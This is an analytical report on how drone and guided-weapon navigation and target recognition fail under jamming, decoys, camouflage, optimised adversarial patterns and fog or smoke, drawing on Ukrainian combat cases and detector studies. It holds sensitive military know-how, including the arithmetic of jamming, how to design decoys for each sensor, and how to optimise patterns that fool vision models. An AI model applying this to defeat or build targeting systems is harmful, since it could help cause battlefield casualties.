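When a jammer is near the target, the operator's link becomes easier to jam as the drone approaches. The operator's signal and the jammer's both travel one way, so with equal transmitters, the ratio of their strengths at the drone depends on the square of the ratio of their distances. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong. The drone also descends as it attacks, so trees or hills may block the operator's signal. Links therefore tend to fail in the last part of the flight, when the operator most needs the picture.

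A drone can lose its link without being jammed. Some Ukrainian drones carry a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and a steep dive can break the connection by turning the antenna away from the satellite. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns* reports that the service also cuts out at certain speeds.

One way to avoid jamming is to replace the drone's radio link with a thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind it, carries pictures and commands, and gives off no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. The operator still sees the picture and chooses the target. However, the drone is useless if the fibre is cut, and Euromaidan Press reports in *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses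 Russian jamming in new footage* that a wireless drone can carry a heavier payload.

### How far an inertial unit can carry a weapon

When the satellite signals disappear, most weapons fall back on the inertial unit, whose position error grows as ½*bt*² for a constant accelerometer error *b*. The weapon also starts with whatever errors it had when the signals failed, so the total is roughly

e = e₀ + v₀t + ½bt²

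Here e₀ and v₀ are the position and speed errors at the last good fix. The table shows only the last term, for an accelerometer error of one thousandth of the pull of gravity, and the area of a circle with that term as its radius.

| Time since last fix | Position error | Area of circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | under 1 m² |
| 60 seconds | 18 m | about 1,000 m² |
| 300 seconds | 440 m | 0.6 km² |
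| 600 seconds | 1.8 km | 10 km² |

Losing satellite signals for ten seconds hardly matters, but after five minutes the weapon could miss a village. Other errors can be larger at first. A speed error of one metre a second adds 60 metres in the first minute, more than three times the drift from the accelerometer error. If the unit's estimate of level is off by only 0.06 degrees, it reads a thousandth of gravity as sideways acceleration and drifts by the distances in the table.

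Better accelerometers and gyroscopes slow this drift, but they cost more, and those in an artillery shell have to survive the shock of firing. Jamming does less harm if it starts shortly before impact, because the shell can finish its flight on its inertial unit. If the shell never gets a good GPS fix, its errors go uncorrected from the start.

### Matching the ground to a stored map

A camera can correct the drift, as a satellite fix would. The drone carries satellite images of its route. Its software adjusts the camera image for the drone's height and tilt, compares it with many places on the stored images, and takes the best match as the drone's position. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of drones that match roads, rivers and the shape of the landscape this way.

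Ukraine and Russia both now appear to use image-based navigation. Iryna Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in the news agency UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the company compares images with a map for the final correction and uses the results to improve the data for its inertial platforms. In October 2026, Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, had warned that Russia's Geran attack drones had it too. Beskrestnov expects satellite navigation to become unusable across Russia, as he says it already is in Ukraine, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

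Navigating by matching camera views to stored images requires a clear view of ground with recognisable features. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a representative of the drone maker KrattWorks gave crossroads as an example of a pattern that lets a lost drone update its position. Open water has no such features. A forest or large field may look much the same for kilometres, snow hides roads, and shelling can change a place until it no longer resembles the stored image. Low cloud or smoke beneath the drone stops the matching.

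The longer the view stays blocked, the harder the next match becomes. The position error grows with the square of time, so the area the software has to search grows with the fourth power of time. After five minutes without a fix, that area is 625 times as large as after one minute, and is more likely to contain a second crossroads that looks like the right one. If the software picks the wrong crossroads, the drone gets a false position without raising an alarm, as it would if it were spoofed.

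Cruise missiles can avoid part of this problem by matching the height of the ground instead of its appearance. They usually measure the height with a downward-facing radar. This method works through cloud but needs hilly ground, and the radar is too heavy and expensive for most small drones.

### Satellite-guided shells and bombs in Ukraine

In early 2023, more than half of the Excalibur shells, American artillery rounds that steer by GPS, that Ukrainian gunners fired hit their targets. Within months, the hit rate was below 10 per cent, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post, whose article the Sun Journal reprinted in May 2024. The New York Times also saw one of the reports, and its article ran in The Japan Times (2024). The Kyiv Post gives the Times's figures as 55 per cent in January 2023 and 6 per cent in August, from a study of nearly 3,000 shells.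 The Washington Post and the Times drew on the same Ukrainian research, so their accounts do not independently confirm each other.

These shells were not autonomous weapons, since soldiers programmed in their target coordinates. The fall in accuracy shows that losing satellite navigation can make a weapon miss even after people have aimed it.

Jamming's share of the fall is less certain. The assessment blamed Russian jamming but cautioned that the gunners fired far fewer shells towards the end and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less effective for unclear reasons. Jamming probably explains a large part of the decline, but the reduced effectiveness of shells without GPS suggests that there was another cause too.

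The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, had a more uneven record. It surprised Russian forces in February 2023, but within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The United States supplied a more resistant version in May. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, although it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes leaked American documents that raised the same concern about jamming.

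The smaller misses are consistent with about a minute of ordinary inertial drift, but the largest are not. With an accelerometer error of a thousandth of gravity, a bomb would take more than eight minutes to drift 1.2 kilometres, which is longer than it stays in the air. The bombs with the largest misses probably had worse sensors than this example assumes, received an inaccurate starting position or speed from the aircraft, or received false positions in flight. Inaccurate data from the aircraft is plausible because, according to the assessments, some Russian jammers disrupted the aircraft's own navigation.

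The GBU-39, a small American bomb, hit its target nearly 90 per cent of the time when aircraft dropped it, but the version launched from the ground on a rocket proved ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that an adapted weapon, which experts took to be this version, had failed for several reasons, including jamming and logistics. The bomb's record when dropped from aircraft was therefore poor evidence of how it would perform when launched from the ground.

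British Storm Shadow cruise missiles were less susceptible to jamming because they use two other navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches terrain to a stored map. But Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to lose much of their effectiveness within a year, as Russian forces learned to counter them. Results from jamming tests therefore go out of date even if the weapon does not change.

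### Target lock

By then, both countries were already working on drones that could finish an attack without a signal. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates the growing effort to at least mid-2023 and says Ukraine wanted to stop losing drones when their operators lost contact with them.

The usual method is called target lock. The operator marks a target in the drone's video. The software stores the marked part of the image and searches each new frame for the best match, updating the stored image as the target appears larger. It then steers the drone to keep the target in the correct part of the picture. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the marked target.

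Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that target lock is very useful because operators often lose the signal just before impact. He also said that all the systems now on the battlefield keep people heavily involved, and that people mostly still choose the targets. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, and HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* both reported on the interview.

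Under the Department of Defense's directive, a drone that only continues towards a target its operator selected is semi-autonomous. Some accounts describe drones closer to the boundary with autonomous weapons. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Reuters report, quotes a pilot whose guidance software is trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he places his mark roughly, from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software moves it onto the car. This only corrects his aim when one car is in view, but when there are two, it may in effect determine which one the drone attacks.

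In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones in Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. This is one side's account of its own operation, without published test data.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is correct only if the starting rate is near 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the improvement would be at least sevenfold. It also notes that precision is not very high, since troops expect a hit within a reasonable radius, not at an exact point. The estimate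 suggests that the technology helps a great deal, but it is too rough to serve as a measurement.

Target lock also covers only the final several hundred metres of the flight, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026). Pilots still fly the drones to the target area by hand, as Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026). If jamming breaks the link before the pilot has marked a target, the software has no target to follow. Developers therefore have a reason to make the software find targets as well as follow them.

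### More work for the camera

When a drone has satellite navigation and a working link, smoke blocks only its view of the target and jamming disrupts only its position fix. A drone built to survive jamming may need cameras to find its position on the map, stay locked on to the target and, in a more autonomous design, recognise the target. Smoke or dust can interrupt all of these functions at once.

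The inertial unit can make up for a brief loss of view if the target stands still. In two seconds, an accelerometer error of a thousandth of gravity shifts the drone's estimated position by only 2 centimetres. But the unit measures only the drone's movement, not the target's. If a lorry brakes at 3 metres per second squared behind the smoke, after two seconds it will be 6 metres from where the tracker predicted, and after four seconds 24 metres.

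When the view returns, the software has to find the lorry again. In a column of similar vehicles, it may lock on to the wrong one, and the operator cannot correct it while the link is jammed. A high success rate in clear air is weak evidence that the software will pick the right lorry in these conditions.

Testing a drone against jamming and smoke separately could miss failures caused by the combination. On a clear day, the drone might withstand jamming because its camera takes over from satellite navigation. In smoke without jamming, it might keep its course by satellite until the view clears. It could pass both tests and still fail when an opponent uses smoke and a jammer together, because it would then have only its inertial unit to navigate by.

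## How decoys, camouflage and altered patterns mislead a weapon

An opponent can also mislead a weapon whose sensors work perfectly. When soldiers place a plywood howitzer in a field, the camera records it accurately, and the error occurs only when the software labels it a gun. Spoofed navigation signals work similarly, because the receiver measures them correctly but calculates a false position.

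Most combat evidence on this kind of deception comes from pilots and drone operators who chose their own targets. The published trials of printed patterns used civilian recognition software.

### Average error and worst-case error

An opponent who has studied a weapon can look for the one condition in which it fails and create that condition every time, whereas the weather does not depend on how the weapon works. Engineers therefore need two measures of error, one for natural conditions and one for conditions an opponent creates.

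Suppose the weapon meets condition *i* in a share pᵢ of its encounters, and misidentifies a share eᵢ of the vehicles it sees in that condition. Its average error is

E_average = Σ pᵢeᵢ

If the opponent can choose the condition from a set A, the worst-case error is the largest eᵢ in that set:

E_worst = max eᵢ, for *i* in A

The table gives invented figures for a drone that looks for military lorries.

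| Condition | Share of expected encounters | Lorries misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, ordinary paint | 80% | 2% |
| Light dust, ordinary paint | 19% | 10% |
| Clear air, striped paint | 1% | 90% |

The drone's average error rate is 4.4 per cent, but an opponent can raise it to 90 per cent by painting stripes on every lorry, without any change to the drone. Testers might miss this weakness, because if they draw 100 encounters at random from the original mix, there is a 37 per cent chance that none includes a striped lorry.

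The worst case depends on A, the set of actions open to the opponent. If A includes every possible action, the error is 100 per cent, because the opponent can put a lorry in a closed shed, where no camera can see it. A worst-case figure is therefore meaningful only alongside a list of the actions it assumes, and that list cannot include tricks nobody has thought of.

Chosen changes also do more damage than random ones of the same size. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by +1 or −1 and add up the results. If noise changes every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about √10,000 × ε, or 100ε. Someone who knows the signs can make every change lower the total, which then falls by 10,000ε, a hundred times as much. Real recognition models are far more complicated, but this adding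 up of small changes is a large part of why a small, well-chosen change can defeat them. A GPS receiver benefits from the same arithmetic when it picks a satellite's known pattern out of noise.

### Decoys

A decoy is an object made to be taken for a real target, and what it has to imitate depends on the sensor. A visible-light camera responds to outline and colour, so painted plywood may be enough. To fool a thermal camera, the decoy needs a warm patch where the engine would be. For radar, three metal plates at right angles, like the reflectors on small boats, send the signal straight back to its source and give a small object a strong echo.

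A weapon with several sensors is harder to mislead because a decoy has to resemble the target on all of them at once. Smoke can take away this advantage. If it blocks the visible-light camera, a heater under a plastic sheet has to resemble the target only on the thermal camera.

Suciu writes in *Война муляжей и мистификаций* that volunteers in Ukraine supply the army with plywood copies of the M777 howitzer that soldiers can assemble in minutes. Some dummy tanks move on their own and give off realistic heat. Suciu also cites a BBC report that more than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are fakes.

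The number of decoys matters as well as their quality. Suppose a weapon's software accepts 90 per cent of real guns and 20 per cent of decoys as targets.

| Real guns | Decoys | Real guns attacked | Decoys attacked | Attacks wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. A trial with one decoy per gun would therefore poorly predict the results on a battlefield with ten decoys per gun.

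Decoys also mislead air defences. Suciu writes that about half of the 810 drones Russia launched in an attack on 7 September were decoys that air defences could not tell apart from armed Shahed drones.

Decoys also fool people. In January 2026, a Russian unit called Rubicon hit a dummy Ukrainian F-16 fighter on an airfield with a BM-35, a drone whose operator sees through its camera. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports that the drone's footage showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. An operator with a live picture may therefore still attack a decoy, although one who knows what to look for can reject it.

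### What NATO hit in Kosovo

NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslav forces in Kosovo is a rare case in which investigators later searched the ground for what pilots had hit. At the end of the war, NATO claimed to have disabled 150 of an estimated 400 Yugoslav tanks there. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that NATO had cut the figure to 110 by July, and that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting.

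A team of 35 experts then visited 429 locations and interviewed witnesses. They examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which The Independent breaks down as follows.

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Accepted on evidence from several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
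| Decoy | 9 |

The first two rows make up NATO's final figure of 93. Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, lists the 26 wrecks as 14 tanks and 12 guns. The gap was wider for armoured personnel carriers, with 12 wrecks against 153 strikes that NATO judged successful.

*Newsweek* magazine accused the US Air Force of suppressing a report with much lower figures than NATO's. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian historian responds to Pentagon report* repeats the lower count of 14 tanks destroyed instead of about 120. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) gives 58 accurate strikes on all kinds of target, compared with the 744 that NATO had confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* counters that the document was a working draft by one part of the investigating team. NATO also argued that Yugoslav troops had removed damaged vehicles for repair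 or spare parts.

Both sides accepted the 14 tank wrecks but disagreed about vehicles that nobody found, and the dispute was never clearly resolved. According to a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the investigators could support only 77 of the 93.

Excluding duplicates, pilots reported 162 strikes. Nine of these, or 6 per cent, certainly hit decoys. If every strike in the "impossible to confirm" row also hit a decoy, the share would be 43 per cent. The true figure probably lies well inside this range, since some of the unconfirmed strikes must have missed, or hit real vehicles that were later moved.

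Pilots chose the targets in Kosovo, so the results of those strikes don't measure how software would have done. They are still relevant to the Pentagon's new plan to let combat performance help decide which autonomous weapons to expand, because they show how hard that performance can be to verify. NATO controlled the ground after the war and sent experts to inspect it, but they could not establish what a third of the reported strikes had hit.

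### Mannequins beside the road

In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described uniformed dummies on pickup trucks with mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. UNN thought the dummies were probably meant to deceive drones that find targets with computer vision, but said there was no reliable data on whether they worked.

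The mannequins' supposed purpose is a guess. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* traces it to analysts at Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, who offered it as a likely explanation. UNIAN's earlier report, *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, described mannequins that seemed intended for drones flown by people, so the tactic is older than the drones it now supposedly targets.

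Decoys probably fool software more easily than they fool a person. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's AI compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator does. An operator who watches for a few minutes might notice that a decoy's gunner never moves, but software that judges one image at a time cannot.

A decoy can also protect real soldiers by making an operator hesitate. Keir Giles, of the think tank Chatham House, pointed out in the UNIAN report that Russian soldiers often play dead when they see a drone, and that mannequins add to the operator's doubt about what is real. Software that doesn't estimate its uncertainty would attack both the soldiers and the mannequins.

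### Camouflage and changed behaviour

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures which features go with each label, and it may rely on features that a person would consider incidental. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* suggests that for Russian lorries these could be forest-green paint and the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion. An opponent can remove these cues by repainting the lorry, even though it remains in full view.

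In 2026, Russian forces began painting bold stripes on lorries as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes would certainly affect a detector whose training pictures did not include them. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, similarly said the stripes make the lorries "out of distribution", meaning unlike what the software was trained on. Both men were making predictions without test results, and nobody has published a count of striped and plain lorries hit.

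One of the drones in these attacks is the American-made Hornet. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, said that a person always authorises the strike. This gives the operator a chance to reject a decoy or a civilian lorry, but it helps less with camouflage, because an operator who oversees several drones may never look closely at a lorry that the software did not flag.

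In 2023, ground crews laid car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. A person can still recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty doing so.

Conventional camouflage can leave the software able to find a vehicle but unable to identify its type. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses a test set with real photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor. Most of the photographs are close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles stay clearly visible, but those with similar structures are hard to tell apart when the covering hides the details that distinguish them.

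Little public material exists, as the same test set shows. It has only 69 images of multispectral camouflage across four vehicle types, about 17 for each. If software identified 80 per cent of 17 images correctly, the statistical uncertainty alone would be about 19 percentage points either way. Few of the photographs also show the vehicles from the angles a drone high above would see.

People can mislead a detection system by changing their behaviour as well as their appearance. The best-known example is an anecdote in *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. Under its Squad X programme, DARPA had developed a system to detect people, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. In Business Insider's account, engineers trained the system with a group of Marines for six days. Eight Marines then placed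 it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind fir branches. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) says that the Marines easily approached the system undetected.

HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* says that Scharre heard the story from a source called Phil, and that the software had learned to detect people walking. The retellings give no detection rate for Marines who walked normally, so we can't compare the failures with a baseline. The system was also a sensor, not a weapon. The story is still useful as an example of deception that required only a fair idea of what the software had been trained on.

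### Patterns optimised against a model

The stripes and the cardboard box came from guesswork, but a designer with access to the recognition model can search systematically for a pattern that misleads it. Researchers call the result an adversarial patch if it is a printed sheet, or adversarial camouflage if it covers the whole object.

In principle, the search works like the simple model with 10,000 pixels. The designer pastes a trial pattern into pictures of vehicles, calculates how each part of the pattern affects the model's score for "vehicle", changes the pattern to lower that score, and repeats. The designer also varies the size, angle and lighting, which favours patterns that do not depend on one exact view.

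Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on software that finds cars in aerial images. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that rises when the software finds more of the cars and falls when it makes false detections. They ran the test on the original images and again with simulated weather, randomly giving each image rain, snow, fog, one of three changes of light or colour, or no change.

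| Pattern pasted into the image | Original images | Simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% |
| Random | 20–40% | 16–29% |
| Optimised | 4–11% | 6–14% |

The score of 34 per cent is an average over conditions that nobody chose to lower the score. An optimised pattern reduces the score in clear images to below the score in bad weather without such a pattern. Comparison with random patterns separates the effect of the design from the effect of covering part of the scene.

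A better search might find a score even lower than the lowest one here. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers used a single detector, YOLOv3, which is several generations old, and had full access to its workings.

Woo and Lee also reproduce results from a physical trial that Du and colleagues published in 2022. The experimenters placed printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed the cars from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. With patterns on the roof, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level in the side street and to between 21 and 75 per cent in the car park.

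Whether the software still reports a car at these levels depends on its detection threshold. If it normally scores a car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a fall to 34 per cent of the normal score gives about 0.31, and the car goes unreported. A fall to 75 per cent gives about 0.68, and the software still reports the car.

A weapon also has more than one chance to detect the car. The cameras in the trial recorded 25 images a second. If a pattern prevented detection in 90 per cent of images, and the images were independent, the software would still have a 93 per cent chance of detecting the car at least once in a second. The real figure would be lower because successive images show the same pattern from nearly the same angle, but even a brief detection may be enough to start a track.

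### Printed patterns in field conditions

The physical trial supports the sceptical view that a printed pattern works reliably only under conditions the opponent cannot control. When researchers pasted patterns into images, those on the ground around the car lowered the detector's confidence the most. In the street, however, the ground patterns left confidence at 43 to 75 per cent of normal, and patterns on the roof lowered it further. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint spoil a pattern that has to line up with the car.

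Patterns on the vehicle also work less well from some angles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that most earlier camouflage methods worked fairly well from the front, the rear and above, but lost much of their effect from the side. In simulated tests, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that its camouflage was also less effective from low angles, where the detector could recognise the car by its uncovered tyres.

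Distance also makes a printed pattern less effective. A car that spans 60 pixels at 60 metres spans 6 at 600 metres through the same lens. At that size, the fine detail of a print blurs into a few patches of colour. The Ukrainian pilot whose software moved his mark onto the car placed the mark from 2 or 3 kilometres away. Unless the camera had a powerful zoom, a detailed pattern would have had no effect at that moment, and the drone would already have been following the car by the time the camera could resolve the pattern.

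Researchers have addressed some of these objections. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* presented a method that its designers say works from all sides and against several models. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) tested a camouflaged car from average heights of 12 to 30 metres, and the average precision of several detectors fell by 19 to 30 percentage points at every height. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) designed patterns against two detectors and found that the patterns also worked on others. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), written with military users in mind, restricted its patterns to a fixed palette like that of ordinary camouflage and tested them on four successive versions of the YOLO detector.

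The conditions in these tests were very different from those on a battlefield. *ComplicitSplat* used computer-rendered scenes, and its detectors scored only 22 to 44 per cent on the car without camouflage. For its physical test, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* projected patterns onto small models and photographed them with a smartphone. The Voronoi patterns were meant for clothing and tested on image collections. Four versions of YOLO are also more similar to one another than to an unknown military model.

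Sceptics are probably right to doubt that printed patterns will work for an opponent who knows little about the weapon. No published result gives a commander good reason to trust such a pattern to hide a lorry from an unfamiliar drone that may arrive from any direction.

Officials who certify a weapon cannot assume that an opponent will stay ignorant of its model, because weapons can be captured or recovered. After a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, an analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target with an AI system, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). If an opponent recovers a working computer, it can test patterns on the actual model as often as it likes. An opponent without the model's internal settings may still be able to design patterns using a substitute model. *Adversarial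 Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how the first physical adversarial camouflage for vehicles came from a second model trained to imitate the detector's responses.

Cruder changes, such as broad stripes, are probably a greater danger for now than printed patterns because they depend on far fewer conditions. Stripes remain visible at distances where a detailed print blurs, they cover the sides as well as the roof, and soldiers can apply them without knowing anything about the model. However, the evidence that they work is weaker, consisting of expert opinion and anecdotes.

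### How a success rate expires

Opponents change their behaviour once they have seen a weapon in use. The Marines took a day to find ways past the detector. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) saw decoys multiply as the Kosovo war went on. Russian lorries have already appeared with black and white swirls instead of the original stripes. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted lorries, after which the other side can change the paint again. Brave1's spokesperson said Ukraine was continuously adapting too.

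A weapon's own records may not show that deception has made it less effective. Suppose 100 lorries use a road, the software flags 90 of them, and 80 per cent of attacks succeed, so the drones destroy 72. The opponent then paints 60 of the lorries. The software still flags 36 of the 40 plain lorries but only 12 of the 60 painted ones, so the drones destroy about 38. The success rate per attack is still 80 per cent, but more than twice as many lorries get through. To notice the decline, someone would have to count the lorries that the drones did not attack.

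Collecting pictures for retraining takes time, and retraining can also increase the risk that the weapon targets civilian vehicles. De Cubber told RFE/RL that the targeting software has to stay tightly constrained so that training on military buses does not lead it to accept school buses as targets. Software that learns to accept lorries in any colour or pattern is less able to use paint to tell military lorries from civilian ones, and both kinds use the roads where the striped lorries appeared.

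## What recognition software does with degraded data, and how a weapon can respond

The stripes on Russian lorries may work because the software's training pictures showed lorries in plain paint. Dust and smoke also make a scene look different from the training pictures, but they change everything in view, including the background.

Engineers measure a recognition model's accuracy on labelled images held back from training. The result applies to new images only if they resemble the test images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A lorry in dust should still be labelled a lorry, but dust can weaken or hide the edges, textures and colours that the model learned to link with that label in clear images.

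Most published tests of recognition with degraded data run civilian software on stored images, not a complete weapon. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a version of a standard photograph collection with added noise, blur, artificial fog and other damage. According to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), tests on such collections showed that models with high accuracy on clean pictures can lose accuracy on damaged ones.

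One military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Its success rate was about 25 per cent after a change of sensor and viewing angle, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Military Times later described this as accuracy in "real conditions", but Defense One describes a subtle change within a test. Both articles rely on an official's summary, so the case illustrates the problem but cannot be used to measure it.

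### Missed targets and broken tracks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added artificial fog in ten steps to videos of small drones filmed from the ground, to isolate the fog's effect. They trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The table gives a strict form of mean average precision, which also reflects how closely the software's box fits the drone.

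| Fog | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 52% |
| Step 1 | 37% | 50% |
| Step 3 | 19% | 46% |
| Step 6 | 7% | 37% |
| Step 10 | 2% | 9% |

For the detector trained on clear images, more than a third of the total loss came at the first step and over 90 per cent by the sixth. A test with only clear air and thick fog would show that the detector fails somewhere in between, but not how early.

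Most of the errors were misses. By the third step, the detector found 38 per cent of the drones, compared with 92 per cent in clear air. The boxes it still drew fitted the drones as well as before. Fog had lowered the contrast between drone and sky so much that most detections scored below the reporting threshold.

The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the image, where the drone usually was. When the researchers spread the fog evenly, the detector scored 49 per cent at the first step and 11 per cent at the tenth. The exact figures depend on the fog model, but the steep early decline appeared with both models.

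Misses also break tracks. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) measured tracking accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / true positions

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. In one video, a small detector trained on clear images scored a perfect 1.0 without fog, 0.27 in medium fog and 0 in the thickest fog. A second tracking program gave almost the same results, because a tracker cannot link detections the detector never made.

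Plain sky contains little that looks like a drone, which may partly explain why false detections were rare. However, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one collection of street images and tested on another also erred mostly by missing objects.

A weapon that fails to detect its target usually fails its mission, but one that detects a false target or mislabels an object can attack the wrong thing. An overall error score that consists mostly of missed detections is a poor measure of how often these more dangerous errors occur.

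### Real smoke and thermal images

The US Army has tested detectors in real smoke. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes how experimenters covered a test range with oil smoke and filmed civilian vehicles, mannequins and obstacles from a drone and a ground robot. They used lasers to measure how much light passed through the smoke, which ranged from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent.

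Four detectors scored between 38 and 51 per cent on vehicles filmed from the drone, and between 21 and 48 per cent from the robot. These scores cover only the smoky images, so they do not show how much of the shortfall the smoke caused. One detector, YOLOX, repeatedly mistook the small contrast boards that the experimenters used to measure the smoke for vehicles.

The smoke was uneven and the lasers measured it along only two paths, so a vehicle could be more or less hidden than the recorded transmission suggests. The published scores also cover only visible-light images, although both machines carried thermal cameras.

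In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) tested how well software could find pedestrians in thermal images from surveillance cameras. They digitally damaged the images in 14 ways and compared several methods of training the same detector.

| Training | Undamaged | Artificial fog | Severe loss of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs only | 71% | 60% | 47% |
| All layers retrained on thermal images | 94% | 51% | 0% |
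| Only the final layers retrained on thermal images | 92% | 87% | 52% |
| Average of the settings in the first two rows | 96% | 85% | 11% |

On undamaged images, one retrained detector scores 94 per cent and the other 92 per cent, so an engineer comparing them only on those images would pick the first. With severe loss of contrast, the first detector finds nothing, while the second still scores 52 per cent. Medeiros and colleagues attribute this to full retraining, which they say makes the model specialise in the new images at the expense of more general features it had learned before.

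A model that combined the settings of the two retrained detectors had the best average score across all 14 kinds of damage, about 76 per cent. It scored only 14 per cent with severe loss of contrast, so a good average can hide a condition in which the software hardly works. A weapon could realistically face that condition, because dust reduces the temperature contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings.

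### What training on degraded images improves

Training on foggy images helps most in moderate fog. At the fifth step in Levy Birkental and colleagues' test, it raised the score from 9 to 41 per cent. In the thickest fog, the detectors trained with and without foggy images both nearly failed. In clear air, fog training lowered the score by 5 percentage points and made a larger share of the detections false. The test used the same kind of artificial fog as the training, so the gain in real fog may be smaller.

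Another approach is to remove the fog from the image before the detector processes it. This helps most when the detector was never trained on foggy images. In the video where the small detector's tracking accuracy fell to 0.27 in medium fog, fog removal restored it to 0.99.

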